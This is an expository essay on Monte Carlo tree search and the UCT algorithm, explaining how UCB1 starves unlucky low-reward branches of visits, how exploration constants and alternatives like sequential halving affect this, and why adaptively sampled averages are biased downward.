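# How Upper Confidence Tree Search Neglects Low-Reward Branches, and What This Does to a Planner's Handling of Risk

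## Bandits, search trees and the UCT algorithm

Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) is a family of algorithms that choose an action by simulation. From a game position, or any other situation where one decision leads to another, the program simulates thousands of possible continuations, records their outcomes, and uses them to decide which continuations to try next. The method can work without a hand-written formula for judging positions, which made it attractive for Go, where programmers had struggled to find a reliable one. Rémi Coulom named the method in 2006. In the same year, Kocsis and Szepesvári introduced its most popular variant, Upper Confidence Trees (UCT), in *Bandit based Monte-Carlo Planning*. AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself, uses a relative of UCT. *Minibal* (2026) still describes AlphaZero's design as a dominant template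 for games in which both players can see the whole position.

UCT is efficient because it gives most of its simulations to actions that have done well so far. Kocsis and Szepesvári motivated this by calculating that if a planner could ignore half of the actions at every step of a lookahead D steps deep, the work would shrink by a factor of 2 to the power D, or about a million for 20 steps. The drawback is that a good action with a few bad early results gets few further simulations to correct its low estimate. How serious this is depends on the rule that allocates the simulations, which comes from the bandit problem, a simpler problem with no tree.

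### Bandits and two kinds of regret

A multi-armed bandit is a row of slot machines, or "arms". Each arm pays out at random from its own fixed distribution, which the player does not know, and every pull spent learning about one arm is a pull not spent on another. Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002), in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, measure a strategy by its regret, the reward that it can expect to lose by not always pulling the best arm. If μ* is the average payout of the best arm, Δᵢ the gap between μ* and the average payout of arm i, and nᵢ the number of times the player has pulled arm i, then after t pulls

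$$R_t = \sum_i \Delta_i \, \mathbb{E}[n_i].$$

If two arms pay 1 with probabilities 0.9 and 0.6, each pull of the worse arm yields 0.3 less on average than a pull of the better one. Lai and Robbins showed in 1985 that, for a large class of payout distributions, the total expected shortfall over t pulls grows at least as fast as the logarithm of t under any strategy.

That total is the cumulative regret. Simple regret counts only the gap of the arm that the player recommends at the end. *Pure Exploration in Finitely–Armed and Continuous–Armed Bandits* (Bubeck, Munos and Stoltz, 2008) illustrates the difference with examples from medicine and cosmetics. In a trial on severely ill patients, every wrong treatment does harm, so cumulative regret is the right measure. A cosmetics firm tests several formulas for a cream before selling any, so only the formula it finally sells matters.

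Simple regret seems to suit game search much better than cumulative regret. Simulating a terrible move takes as much computing time as simulating a brilliant one, and usually only the move finally played earns a reward, as Tolpin and Shimony (2012) point out in *MCTS Based on Simple Regret*. Bubeck, Munos and Stoltz prove that the smaller a strategy's guaranteed cumulative regret, the larger its simple regret must be in some problems. A strategy with logarithmic cumulative regret can reduce its simple regret at best polynomially in the number of pulls, while equal sampling reduces it exponentially. These results apply to long runs, and Bubeck and colleagues found that strategies designed for cumulative regret can still give the better recommendation after a small or moderate number of pulls.

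### UCB1

UCT inherits its selection rule from UCB1, which Auer and his co-authors designed for the cumulative measure. After one pull of every arm, UCB1 always pulls the arm with the highest score:

$$\text{score}_i = \bar{X}_i + c\sqrt{\frac{\ln t}{n_i}}$$

The first term is the average reward from arm i so far. The second is the exploration bonus, which shrinks as the arm's count nᵢ rises and grows slowly as other arms are pulled and t increases. The exploration constant c sets the weight of the bonus relative to the average reward.

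For rewards between 0 and 1, the theoretical value of c is √2. It comes from Hoeffding's inequality, by which the average of n such rewards falls short of its true mean by a or more with probability at most exp(−2na²). Setting a to the bonus, √(2 ln t / n), makes this bound exp(−4 ln t), or t⁻⁴, which is one in a hundred million after 100 pulls. An arm's score therefore very probably exceeds its true mean, and an arm can have the top score either because its rewards have been high or because the player has hardly tried it.

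Auer and colleagues proved that the regret of UCB1 stays within a constant factor of the logarithm of t, at every t and for any payouts between 0 and 1. In the example with arms at 0.9 and 0.6, their bound is about 247 after 10,000 pulls, whereas splitting the pulls evenly between the arms would give a regret of 1,500.

### One simulation, step by step

A search tree has the current position at its root. Each node is a position, and each branch is an available action together with everything that can follow it. UCT treats each node as a separate bandit whose arms are the branches below it, and the reward for an arm is the result of a simulation that passed through it. The standard bandit problem assumes that each arm's rewards follow a fixed distribution, but the results from a branch drift because the search changes its choices further down the tree as it runs.

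Suppose the root has three moves, a win counts 1 and a loss 0, and 12 simulations have produced the following record. Scores use c = √2.

| Move | Visits | Wins | Average | Bonus | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 6 | 4 | 0.667 | 0.910 | 1.577 |
| B | 4 | 2 | 0.500 | 1.115 | 1.615 |
| C | 2 | 0 | 0.000 | 1.576 | 1.576 |

The thirteenth simulation goes through the four steps that Browne, Powley and colleagues (2012), in *A Survey of Monte Carlo Tree Search Methods*, describe.

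1. Select. B has the highest score, so the simulation goes to B, although A has the better average. Say that the opponent has four replies to B and that the tree already holds three of them, each with one visit. One reply is untried, so the descent stops here. Had the tree held all four, UCB1 would have chosen among them and the descent would have continued.
2. Expand. The program adds the untried reply to the tree as a new node.
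3. Evaluate. From the new node the program plays random moves for both sides until the game ends. Call this a playout, and say that it ends in a win for the player at the root.
4. Back up. The result travels up the path. The new node now has one visit, B has 3 wins from 5 visits, and the root has 7 wins from 13.

The scores for the next simulation are 1.591 for A, 1.613 for B and 1.602 for C, so B still has the highest score. C's score rose without a visit, only because t went from 12 to 13. This slow rise eventually gets a neglected branch another try, though the wait can be long. If the playout had ended in a loss, B would have dropped to 1.413 and the fourteenth simulation would have gone to C.

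The example also depends heavily on c. In the encyclopedia entry *Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, Winands treats c as a constant to tune by experiment and gives 0.4 as an example. With c = 0.4, the table's scores become 0.924 for A, 0.815 for B and 0.446 for C, so A gets the thirteenth simulation and C is far from getting a third visit. Winands adds that the best constant is usually very small or even zero when a program combines several of the common enhancements. The guarantees that follow from using √2 do not automatically apply to programs tuned this way.

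In a two-player game, a good result for one side is bad for the other, so each move must be scored from the viewpoint of the player who chooses it. The win in the example counts as 1 for move B, which the root player chooses, but as 0 for the new reply, which the opponent chooses. Programs that score a win as +1 and a loss as −1 get the same effect by reversing the sign at each level as they pass the result up the tree. Without the reversal, the simulated opponent would favour replies that help the root player. The range from −1 to +1 is twice as wide as the range from 0 to 1, so c has to double to keep the same balance between exploration and exploitation.

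When time runs out, Kocsis and Szepesvári's algorithm returns the move with the highest average reward. Many programs instead return the move with the most visits, as AlphaZero does according to *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* (2020). The two rules usually agree. When they disagreed, the Go program Erica kept searching until they matched, and Browne and colleagues report that this raised its win rate against the program GNU Go from 47% to 55%. Neither rule picks a move with a low average and few visits, however good it really is.

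### What the 2006 theorem promises

Kocsis and Szepesvári made two claims that matter for neglected branches. The first is that UCB1 "never stops exploring", because each branch's visit count grows at least in proportion to the logarithm of the total. UCT therefore never prunes, or permanently removes, a branch. The second is that the probability of choosing a wrong move at the root goes to zero, at a polynomial rate, as the number of simulations goes to infinity. Statisticians call such an algorithm consistent. Shah, Xie and Xu (2019), in *Non-Asymptotic Analysis of Monte Carlo Tree Search*, judged the proof incomplete and proved convergence for a version with a different bonus.

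Even taken at face value, consistency says nothing about a fixed budget. A planner with 800 simulations, or 800,000, may still be in the stretch where an early mistake decides the outcome, and the theorem would be just as true. Nor does the error bound behind it help much. When the best arm leads by at least 0.1, that bound has the form

$$P(\text{wrong arm}) \le C\, t^{-\frac{\rho}{2}\left(\frac{0.1}{36}\right)^2}$$

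where C and ρ are constants that the paper leaves unspecified. Setting ρ to 1 for illustration makes the exponent about 0.000004, and halving the bound then takes 2 to the power 259,200 times as many simulations.

Real searches do far better than this. Kocsis and Szepesvári tested UCT on random game trees, some with two moves per position and a depth of 20, others with eight moves and a depth of eight. UCT settled on the correct move after examining about as many leaf positions as alpha-beta search, the standard method for two-player games, which skips only lines that cannot affect the result. But each data point is an average over 200 trees with 200 runs on each, so the results don't show how badly the search can fail on a particular tree.

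### Luck in a game without dice

Chess and Go involve no chance, but the result of searching either game can still depend on luck, most obviously because playouts are random. In the example above, a single playout determined whether the next simulation went to B or to C.

Many programs replace the playout with an evaluation function, a formula or neural network that estimates the value of a position. Its errors can do the same damage. The AlphaZero paper, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), acknowledges that a neural network may introduce "spurious approximation errors" but argues that they tend to cancel when the search averages over a large subtree. A branch with two visits has a very small subtree, so there is little averaging. A fixed network also gives the same value each time it evaluates the same position, so only evaluating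 other positions further down the branch can dilute the error. Kocsis and Szepesvári included this kind of error in a test on a sailing problem, where they shifted the true value of every state by up to 10% in either direction and kept the shifts fixed for the whole run.

Luck also comes from the order in which the search tries moves. Suppose that C in the example wins only if the player follows it with one particular move out of ten. The first visits below C will probably go to the other nine, and C's average will be low even if every evaluation is accurate. Standard UCT picks among untried moves at random. AlphaZero's selection rule, PUCT, instead uses a prior, which is the probability a neural network assigns to each move before the search tries it.

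### Three meanings of risk

Bad luck of this kind can affect how a planner handles risk, a word with several meanings that are easy to run together.

Risk can refer to a preference about variability. *Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning with Itakura-Saito Loss* (2025) gives a simple example, a choice between a certain reward of 0 and a coin flip between +1 and −1. Both have an expected reward of 0. A risk-averse agent takes the certain 0, a risk-seeking agent takes the flip, and a risk-neutral agent has no preference. The UCT formula includes no such preference, because it values a branch by its average reward. If a UCT planner picks the certain 0 much more than half the time, the cause must be how it samples.

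A second meaning is variation in the planner's own choice. If the same search runs 100 times on one position with different random numbers, it may choose A 60 times and B 40 times. The choice is then path-dependent, because it depends on the luck of early results. This variation does not make the outcomes bad, since A and B may be equally good moves. For learning algorithms, *Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) measures variation across training runs by the range that contains the middle half of their performance results.

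The same paper measures exposure to rare, severe losses separately, using conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average result in the worst few per cent of cases. *Beyond Rewards in Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Defence* (2026) applies CVaR to agents that defend computer networks, where the worst case is a particular concern. An action that gains 1 point in 99 cases out of 100 and loses 50 in the other averages 0.49 points, but its CVaR for the worst 1% is −50.

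A planner can do well by one of these measures and very badly by another. For example, a search that overlooks a forced loss may pick the losing move on every one of its 100 runs. Its choice would not vary between runs and it would not be risk-seeking, but it would lose every game against an opponent who finds the refutation.

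## How visits are shared out, and how long an unlucky branch waits

UCB1 always visits the branch with the highest score, and a visit usually lowers that score because the exploration bonus shrinks. Once another branch has the highest score, UCB1 visits that one instead. Over a long run, this keeps all the scores roughly equal, which is enough to work out how many visits each branch receives.

Suppose that a node has two branches. The leader has n₁ visits. The other has n₂ visits and an average reward that is lower by a gap g. If the two scores are equal, then

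$$c\sqrt{\frac{\ln t}{n_2}} = g + c\sqrt{\frac{\ln t}{n_1}} \quad\text{and so}\quad n_2 = \frac{c^2 \ln t}{\left(g + c\sqrt{\ln t / n_1}\right)^2}.$$

When the leader has enough visits to make its own bonus negligible, the formula reduces to c² ln t / g². The leader's bonus matters a great deal at small gaps, as in the figures for c = √2 and 10,000 visits.

| Gap | Visits by c² ln t / g² | Visits with the leader's bonus included |
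| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.4 | 115 | 94 |
| 0.1 | 1,842 | 877 |
| 0.01 | 184,207 | 4,190 |

The short formula fails in the last row, where it gives the trailing branch more visits than the whole search has. Han, Khamaru and Zhang (2024), in *UCB algorithms for multi-armed bandits*, proved that the full formula is accurate for arms with normally distributed rewards, in a version of UCB1 that knows the total number of pulls in advance. In their simulations with two arms and 3,000 pulls, the average counts over 1,000 runs closely matched the full formula. They also found that the short formula works only when the gap is well above a threshold, which is about 0.04 for the settings in the table. *Inference with the Upper Confidence Bound Algorithm* (2024) proves that arms with a gap far below that threshold end up with equal shares of the pulls.

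UCB1 therefore gives many visits to a close second and few to a branch that is clearly behind. More computing time does little to change this, because the logarithm in UCB1's exploration term grows slowly. With a gap of 0.4, the trailing branch gets about 94 visits in a search of 10,000 simulations and about 168 in a search of a million. The guarantees in the original UCT paper are much looser than these figures. For the same gap and 10,000 simulations, Kocsis and Szepesvári's upper bound on the expected visits is more than 1,840, and their lower bound is an unspecified multiple of ln t.

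The formula uses the gap between the branches' average rewards so far, so a good branch that started badly gets as few visits as a bad branch with the same record.

In a tree, the shortage also grows with depth. Suppose every node has two branches, one of which trails by 0.4 for the player to move, and we follow the trailing branch each time. Of 10,000 simulations, about 94 reach the first level, 17 the second and 5 the third. Equal sampling would send 5,000, 2,500 and 1,250. If the one move that rescues the branch is at the third level, the search has only about five simulations to find it.

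### One bad result

The formula describes a long run, but a branch can get into trouble on its first visit. Consider a choice between a safe move that always returns 0.5 and a risky move that returns 0 on its first trial. After one visit to each, the risky move has to wait until its bonus makes up the difference of 0.5, which happens when

$$c\sqrt{\ln t}\left(1 - \frac{1}{\sqrt{t-1}}\right) > 0.5.$$

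If the second trial also returns 0, the risky move has two visits and a smaller bonus, so the next wait is longer. The table lists the simulation in which each new trial occurs.

| Exploration constant | Second trial | Third trial, after two zeros |
| --- | --- | --- |
| √2 | 5th | 8th |
| 0.4 | 18th | 84th |
| 0.2 | 822nd | about 287,000th |

With c = 0.2, the safe move gets about 820 visits in a row before the search tries the risky one again. A third reward of zero would delay the next trial until around simulation 140 million. The waits grow this long because a branch with n visits is not tried again until roughly simulation t = exp(n g² / c²). Halving c or doubling the gap g multiplies the exponent by four.

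Now suppose the risky move wins 60% of the time, which makes it the better move. Its first trial still fails in 40% of searches. With 800 simulations and c = 0.2, each of those searches visits the better move only once and estimates its value at 0.

*The Fragility of Optimized Bandit Algorithms* (Fan and Glynn, 2021) shows that this kind of bad start is the main way for an efficient bandit algorithm to fail badly. The paper studies algorithms whose expected regret grows as slowly as possible. For these algorithms, the probability that regret exceeds a large amount x shrinks only about as fast as 1/x. When regret is large, it is typically because the best arm gave below-average rewards in its first few plays and the algorithm then rarely returned to it, while the inferior arms behaved as usual. Doubling the amount of exploration makes the probability shrink like 1/x², but the algorithm then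 routinely pulls bad arms more often.

Fan and Glynn also show that if the best arm's rewards vary more than the algorithm assumes, expected regret can grow as a power of t, and with enough extra noise almost in proportion to t. Using a small exploration constant amounts to assuming too little noise. In their setting, c = 0.2 would suit rewards with a standard deviation of about 0.14, while the result of a game that either side is equally likely to win has a standard deviation of 0.5. Their theorem concerns normally distributed rewards, so it applies to wins and losses only by analogy, but the waiting times above are consistent with it.

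Han and colleagues note that with very little exploration, the typical regret is far below the expected regret, because a few disastrous runs account for most of the expectation. So a programmer who tries a small exploration constant on a handful of positions will probably see it do well.

### Why programs use small constants anyway

Setting c = √2 looks much worse at a node with 30 branches, an ordinary number of legal moves in chess, than it does in the two-branch example. Suppose that one move leads and the other 29 each trail by 0.1. With c = √2, 10,000 simulations give the leader only about 910 visits and each of the others about 313. About 91% of the simulations go to inferior moves, leaving few to search the best one deeply. With c = 0.2, the proportions are reversed, and the leader gets about 9,060 visits while each of the others gets about 33.

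The theoretical constant is also chosen to handle the noisiest possible rewards between 0 and 1, such as coin flips. If an evaluation function scores most positions within a few hundredths of each other, a bonus that large outweighs the differences the search is meant to measure. In their tests on random game trees, Kocsis and Szepesvári used a different bonus that decays with depth, because values converge faster in deterministic problems.

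Many programs also have other ways to revive a neglected move. *To UCT, or not to UCT?* (Domshlak and Feldman, 2013) cites the Go program MoGo, which performed best with c = 0 when it used rapid action value estimation (RAVE). RAVE credits a move with the results of simulations in which the same move came up later, so the move's estimate can recover without a visit to its own branch. MoGo's developers estimated that RAVE was worth several thousand UCT simulations. The paper concludes that most of the strength of successful programs came from such additions, and little from the UCB1 rule.

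A small constant is still not safe in general. The same paper cites planners for real-time strategy games where no single value of c worked well across the whole game, even after extensive tuning. The best constant depends on the gaps and the noise at each node, but a program normally uses the same one at every node.

### Starved or purged?

In plain UCT, a branch that must wait until simulation 287,000 for its next visit stays in the tree. It keeps its visit count and average reward, and its exploration bonus keeps rising. A search that stops after 10,000 simulations plays the same move as it would if the branch had been deleted. The difference matters for fixing the problem, because a longer search or a larger exploration constant can lead the search back to a neglected branch but can't restore a deleted one.

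Several variants of tree search delete branches or keep them out for a time. In progressive widening, a heuristic ranks the moves at a node, and the search admits them in that order as visits accumulate. If the number of admitted moves is limited to the square root of the visit count, the move ranked 30th enters after 900 visits. Progressive unpruning starts with all the moves, cuts the list to a promising few after a set number of visits, and then gradually readmits the rest. In both cases, a move's wait depends on its heuristic rank. Early luck has no effect until the move is admitted, but a good move that the heuristic ranks last may get no visits at all.

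Sequential halving, unlike UCT, permanently discards branches. It divides its budget into equal phases, shares each phase equally among the remaining branches, and then drops the worse half. With 16 branches and 10,000 simulations, there are four phases of 2,500. Every branch gets 156 visits before the first cut, the surviving eight get another 312 each, and the two finalists end with about 2,340 each. An unlucky branch often fares better than it would under UCT, because one zero among 156 results barely lowers its average. But with only 64 simulations for the same 16 branches, each branch gets one visit in the first phase, so a single bad result can eliminate the best move.

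Sequential Halving has to know its budget in advance. Sagers, Winands and Soemers (2024), in *Anytime Sequential Halving in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, removed this requirement by repeating many short passes of the method. Each pass gives every branch one visit, the best half two more, the best quarter four more, and so on. With 16 branches, a pass takes 64 simulations, so even a branch that never reaches the best half gets one visit in every 64. Its visit count grows linearly with the length of the search, whereas under UCB1 it would grow logarithmically.

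A program that runs out of memory can also remove nodes, recycling those it has gone longest without visiting. These tend to lie in neglected branches. If the parent node stores the branch's visit count and average, the low estimate survives but the analysis behind it is lost. If the deleted node stored them, the search treats the branch as untried and visits it again the next time it passes through the parent, which can end the branch's neglect.

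Many programs also discard much of the tree after each move, keeping only the subtree below the new position as the start of the next search. This loss is mostly harmless, because the game can no longer reach the discarded positions except through a different order of moves. The visit counts in the kept subtree are a bigger concern, because they reflect the old search's preferences. If the opponent chooses a reply that trailed the expected one by 0.4, the program may inherit about 94 simulations of the new position instead of nearly 10,000.

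### The objection that UCB1 has the wrong goal

Rarely visiting low-reward branches keeps cumulative regret low, but simple regret is usually the better measure for planning. Tolpin and Shimony argue that once the search has found the best move, exploitation has no further use, and visits should go wherever they could still change the decision. *Monte Carlo Tree Search with Boltzmann Exploration* (2024) adds that a search judged by simple regret isn't penalized for visiting apparently bad actions to confirm that they are bad.

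Tolpin and Shimony propose changing the rule at the root only. Further down, they reason, the search mainly needs a good estimate of what a position is worth, and concentrating on the best continuations is a reasonable way to get one. They keep UCB there and test two replacements at the root. The first, ½-greedy, gives half of the visits to the current leader and divides the other half equally among the remaining moves. With 30 moves and 10,000 simulations, even the worst gets about 172 visits. The second keeps the form of UCB1 but replaces the logarithm with a square root:

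$$\text{score}_i = \bar{X}_i + c\sqrt{\frac{\sqrt{t}}{n_i}}$$

This small change makes the waits much shorter. In the example with the safe and the risky move, with c = 0.2, the second trial now comes on simulation 68 instead of 822, and the third on simulation 233 instead of about 287,000. With c = √2 and a gap of 0.4, the trailing branch gets about 670 of 10,000 visits, up from 94. Tolpin and Shimony derive bounds on simple regret that fall exponentially for ½-greedy and faster than any polynomial for the square-root rule, but both bounds hold only beyond some unspecified number of samples.

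They compared the rules on sets of 32 arms that paid 0 or 1, averaging over 10,000 experiments, and at least one of the new rules beat UCB at every budget. They then designed two-level trees on which equal sampling would fail. Each move at the root led to a choice between two outcomes whose values averaged 0.5, so only a search that favoured the better outcome could tell the moves apart. With 16 or 64 moves at the root, using one of the new rules there and UCB below again gave the lowest regret, and the advantage grew with the number of moves. The square-root rule did worse than UCT when there were few samples.

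The third test was the sailing problem from the original UCT paper. The square-root rule beat UCT at every value of c tested, ½-greedy beat it at all but a narrow range of values, and both were less sensitive to c than UCT was. *Doing Better Than UCT* (2014), a shorter paper by the same two authors, reports that plain UCB improves when its constant is larger at the root than below it, so some of the gain is available without a new rule.

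Tolpin and Shimony's most direct answer to the objection estimates the value of information, meaning the gain that could come from a better decision after one more sample. Their estimate for a trailing move i is

$$\frac{1-\bar{X}_{\text{best}}}{n_i+1}\,\exp\!\left(-2(\bar{X}_{\text{best}}-\bar{X}_i)^2 n_i\right).$$

The first factor reflects how much the move could gain and how far one result could shift its average, and the second bounds the chance that the move is really better. For the leader, the estimate uses the runner-up's average as the possible gain. In the safe-and-risky example that average is 0, so another visit to the safe move has an estimated value of 0, compared with about 0.15 for the risky move, and the search returns to the risky move at once. This scheme had the lowest regret of the methods tested on deceptive trees with 32 moves, though the paper that proposed it calls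 the estimates crude and offers no formal analysis.

The objection has a good reply in games, where a program that keeps its subtree does not waste the extra visits to its best move, because they become the start of the next search. Tolpin and Shimony acknowledge that the Go program Pachi reuses its subtree in this way and so violates their assumption. In their early experiments on Go, the value-of-information scheme appeared to beat UCT, but only with reuse switched off, which they concede was not really a fair comparison.

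Later work has strengthened the theoretical case more than the practical one. *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012) describes Successive Rejects, a bandit strategy that drops one arm per phase and whose simple regret falls exponentially with the budget. Domshlak and Feldman's BRUE algorithm achieves an exponential rate for whole trees. Each of its simulations plays random moves down to a certain depth and the best-looking moves after that, and it updates only the estimate for the last random move. Bad exploratory moves therefore do not lower the averages above them, and no branch is neglected. In sailing problems on 10×10 and 20×20 grids, BRUE soon overtook UCT, but UCT sometimes found a reasonable action first. A refined version, which delays expanding new positions until a test justifies it, beat UCT from the start. It also came first in all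 five domains when Domshlak and Feldman compared algorithms on benchmarks from a 2011 planning competition. These results are for their own algorithm, without the game-specific heuristics that strong programs use.

Sequential halving has spread further. *Monte Carlo Search Algorithms Discovering Monte Carlo Tree Search Exploration Terms* (2024) lists programs that use it at the root or throughout the tree, and according to *Twice Sequential Monte Carlo for Tree Search* (2025), the AlphaZero variant Gumbel AlphaZero uses it at the root. Sagers and colleagues provide the broadest comparison with UCT, covering ten board games at seven budgets from 1,000 to 50,000 simulations per move, with 150 games per pairing. Sequential halving at the root won about 73% to 81% of its Gomoku games. In Hex it won 79% at 1,000 simulations but only 53% at 20,000, and in Yavalath UCT won 63% at 10,000 simulations.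 Most other results were close to even. On bandit problems with ten arms, UCB1 had lower simple regret than the halving methods at some budgets, but its performance varied substantially more.

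## Why underestimates outlast overestimates

A search usually corrects an overestimate from a lucky start within a handful of trials, but an underestimate from an unlucky start can last for the whole search. In the earlier choice between a safe move worth 0.5 and a risky one, with c = 0.2, if the risky move loses its first trial, the search doesn't try it again until simulation 822. Now suppose the risky move wins only 40% of the time but wins its first trial. Its average is then 1, so the search tries it again in the next simulation and keeps testing it while it looks clearly better than the safe move. On average, it takes five more trials for its losses to catch up with its wins.

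In *Adaptation as Information Restriction* (2001), Denrell and March called this asymmetry the hot stove effect. The name alludes to Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove lid once and never sat on one again, hot or cold. *The Hot Stove Effect* (2023), a book chapter reviewing the research, gives the example of restaurants. People return to the ones they like and avoid those where they had a poor meal, so they rarely find out when a poor meal was an exception.

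Denrell and March argued that learning alone could explain why people and organisations often seem to avoid risk and resist change, tendencies that had usually been attributed to character and culture. They reasoned that any process that repeats past successes is biased against options that at first look worse than they are, especially risky or new ones. The bias shrinks if the learner adapts more slowly or less precisely, but such a learner also stays longer with options that really are bad. A programmer who raises UCB1's exploration constant faces much the same trade-off.

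### A smaller sample is enough

Early models of the hot stove effect assumed that a learner might abandon a disappointing option altogether, which UCT never does. *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2024, expanding Denrell's 2020 conference paper of the same title) showed that the bias survives when a bad impression only reduces sampling. For example, a firm that prefers graduates of university A may still hire a few from university B when too many of its first choices turn it down, so it keeps learning about B's graduates, but slowly.

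In Denrell's main example, a learner takes two draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If their average is positive, the learner takes ten more draws, and if it is negative, only one more. The learner then averages all the draws. The expected value of this average is −0.141, although the true mean is 0 and the learner weights every draw equally.

The cause is the weight of the first two draws in the final average. After a good start they are two draws out of 12, with a weight of 1/6. After a bad start they are two out of three, with a weight of 2/3. The later draws average zero, so a first average of +1 shrinks to an expected 0.167, while a first average of −1 shrinks only to −0.667. Good and bad starts are equally likely, and the first average is typically 0.564 away from zero, so the expected final average is

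$$\tfrac{1}{2} \times 0.564 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{6} - \tfrac{2}{3}\right) = -0.141.$$

Denrell reports that 58.7% of the final averages are negative, and an exact calculation gives 58.5%. About 80% of the learners who start below zero finish below it, compared with 37% of those who start above zero.

With k first draws, then h more after a good start or l more after a bad one, and a standard deviation of σ, the bias is

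$$-\frac{\sigma\sqrt{k}\,(h-l)}{\sqrt{2\pi}\,(k+l)(k+h)}.$$

In the example, the learner takes one more draw after a bad start. If it stopped instead, the bias would be −0.235, and if it took five more draws, the bias would be −0.034. The bias is proportional to the standard deviation, so with one more draw and a standard deviation of 5, it would be −0.705. If the learner took more draws after a bad start than after a good one, the bias would be positive.

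Denrell proves that for any payoff distribution, not just the normal, the final average is too low in expectation if the size of the second sample rises with the first average. If the distribution is also symmetric with a single peak, more than half of all learners end up with an average below the true mean. Learners who give recent results more weight have a negative bias too.

Pooling all the draws from many learners would remove the bias, because the long records that follow lucky starts would count for more than the short records that follow unlucky ones. The bias appears when each learner's average counts equally, regardless of how many draws it contains. A planner is exposed to this bias because it runs one search and acts on the resulting averages.

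A reasonable response is that the learner should trust a small sample less. A Bayesian learner does this by combining the data with a prior belief about the option's value. In Denrell's version, the true mean is drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the learner knows this. The learners' final beliefs then average 0, because a rational learner who could predict which way the next results would move its belief would already have moved it.

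With the same sampling plan, 53.4% of Bayesian learners still end up believing that the option's mean is negative, although they all know that only half of such means are negative. The share rises to 57.7% when the payoffs are much noisier. The average belief stays at 0 because the negative beliefs are based on only three draws and remain close to the prior, while the positive ones are based on 12 and can move further from it. UCT uses plain averages, so it has no prior to moderate its estimates after a bad start.

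### Every arm too low on average

Nie, Tian and colleagues (2018), in *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias*, proved a similar result for algorithms that choose among several arms over many rounds. Their theorem has two conditions. The first, called Exploit, is that if the algorithm picks an arm, it would also have picked that arm if the arm's average had been higher and everything else had been the same. The second, independence of irrelevant options, is that when the algorithm passes over an arm, that arm's results do not affect which of the others it picks. Under these conditions, at any time fixed in advance, the expected average of every arm is at or below its true mean. The two are equal only if the number of times the algorithm pulls the arm does not depend on the arm's own results.

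UCB1 meets both conditions, because an arm's score rises with its average and does not depend on the results of the other arms. The bias therefore affects the best arm as well as the bad ones.

Nie and colleagues work out a case with three pulls. Each of two arms gives a reward of 0 or 1. The algorithm pulls each arm once, then pulls the one with the better result again, choosing arm 1 if they tie. Suppose both arms give 1 half the time. The four pairs of first results are then equally likely, and the table shows the expected averages after the third pull.

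| First results (arm 1, arm 2) | Third pull | Average of arm 1 | Average of arm 2 | Higher of the two averages |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0, 0 | Arm 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 1, 1 | Arm 1 | 0.75 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | Arm 1 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 |
| 0, 1 | Arm 2 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Mean of the four cases | | 0.4375 | 0.4375 | 0.6875 |

Both arms have a true mean of 0.5, and the algorithm underestimates each by 0.0625 on average. When arm 1 fails and arm 2 succeeds, arm 1's estimate stays at 0 because it gets no second pull. When the results are reversed, arm 1 gets a second pull, which lowers its expected average from 1 to 0.75.

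In a larger simulation, Nie and colleagues ran lil' UCB, a refined version of UCB1, on five arms with normally distributed rewards and means between 0.25 and 1. After 100 pulls, it had underestimated at least three of the five arms in 74% of 10,000 trials. With sample sizes fixed in advance, this would happen in half of the trials.

They also found that an arm's bias depends on the other arms. The bias is largest when one bad result can decide whether the arm gets pulled again. In a test with three arms, the second-best arm's bias grew as the arms' means moved further apart. The worst arm's bias grew at first and then shrank, probably because a very bad arm gets few pulls whether its results are lucky or not.

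### The chosen move can still look too good

The last column of the table shows the opposite bias. If the algorithm recommends the arm with the higher average, its expected estimate for that arm is 0.6875, although both arms are worth 0.5. The algorithm underestimates each arm on average but overestimates the one it recommends, because the recommended arm varies from run to run and an arm tends to be recommended when its results have been lucky.

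Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2019), in *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?*, made this objection to the earlier paper and called its title "unfortunately misleading for practitioners". Results can influence three decisions: which arm to sample, when to stop and which arm to report. Shin and colleagues proved that sampling the better-looking arms more often pushes averages down when the stopping time and the reported arm are fixed in advance. Stopping sooner after good results, or reporting the best-looking arm, pushes averages up when the other two decisions do not depend on the data. For example, someone who tosses a fair coin until the first head and reports the proportion of heads will report 0.693 on average.

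When a procedure combines several of these decisions, the bias can be positive or negative. Under its standard stopping rule, lil' UCB ends the run once one arm has far more pulls than all the others together. Shin and colleagues showed that the average of the arm it reports is then always too high in expectation. Their general theorem does not determine the sign of the bias for UCT, which usually runs for a fixed budget but picks its final move from the data. The small example shows that a positive bias is possible, so a planner's estimate for the move it plays may be too high even if its estimate for each available move is too low on average.

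### How large the bias is under UCB1

The size of the bias depends on how strongly an arm's visits respond to its luck. Shin and colleagues show that the bias of an arm at a fixed time is

$$-\frac{\text{Cov}(\bar{X}_i,\, n_i)}{\mathbb{E}[n_i]},$$

where the covariance in the numerator is positive if the arm tends to get more pulls when its average is high. Wang, Chen and Lu (2026), in *Sharp Characterization of Bias in Post-Bandit Inference*, worked out this covariance for UCB1 and related rules in long runs.

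Write the exploration bonus as f/√n, so that f = c√(ln T) for UCB1 after T pulls in total. Suppose that an arm's average is too low by one standard error, which is σ/√n and measures the typical error of an average of n independent results. UCB1 keeps the scores of all arms roughly equal, so the arm's bonus must be higher by the same amount. For that, the arm needs to have received a fraction of about 2σ/f fewer pulls. With c = √2, rewards with a standard deviation of 0.5 and 10,000 pulls, this is a reduction of 23%. Putting this response into the covariance formula gives a bias of about

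$$-\frac{2\sigma^2}{f\sqrt{n}}$$

for an arm that is clearly worse than the best. If m arms are tied for best, the formula for each of them has an extra factor of 1 − 1/m. The tied arms share a nearly fixed number of pulls, so bad luck that hits all of them equally leaves their shares unchanged. A single best arm has a much smaller bias, because it gets nearly all the pulls whatever its luck.

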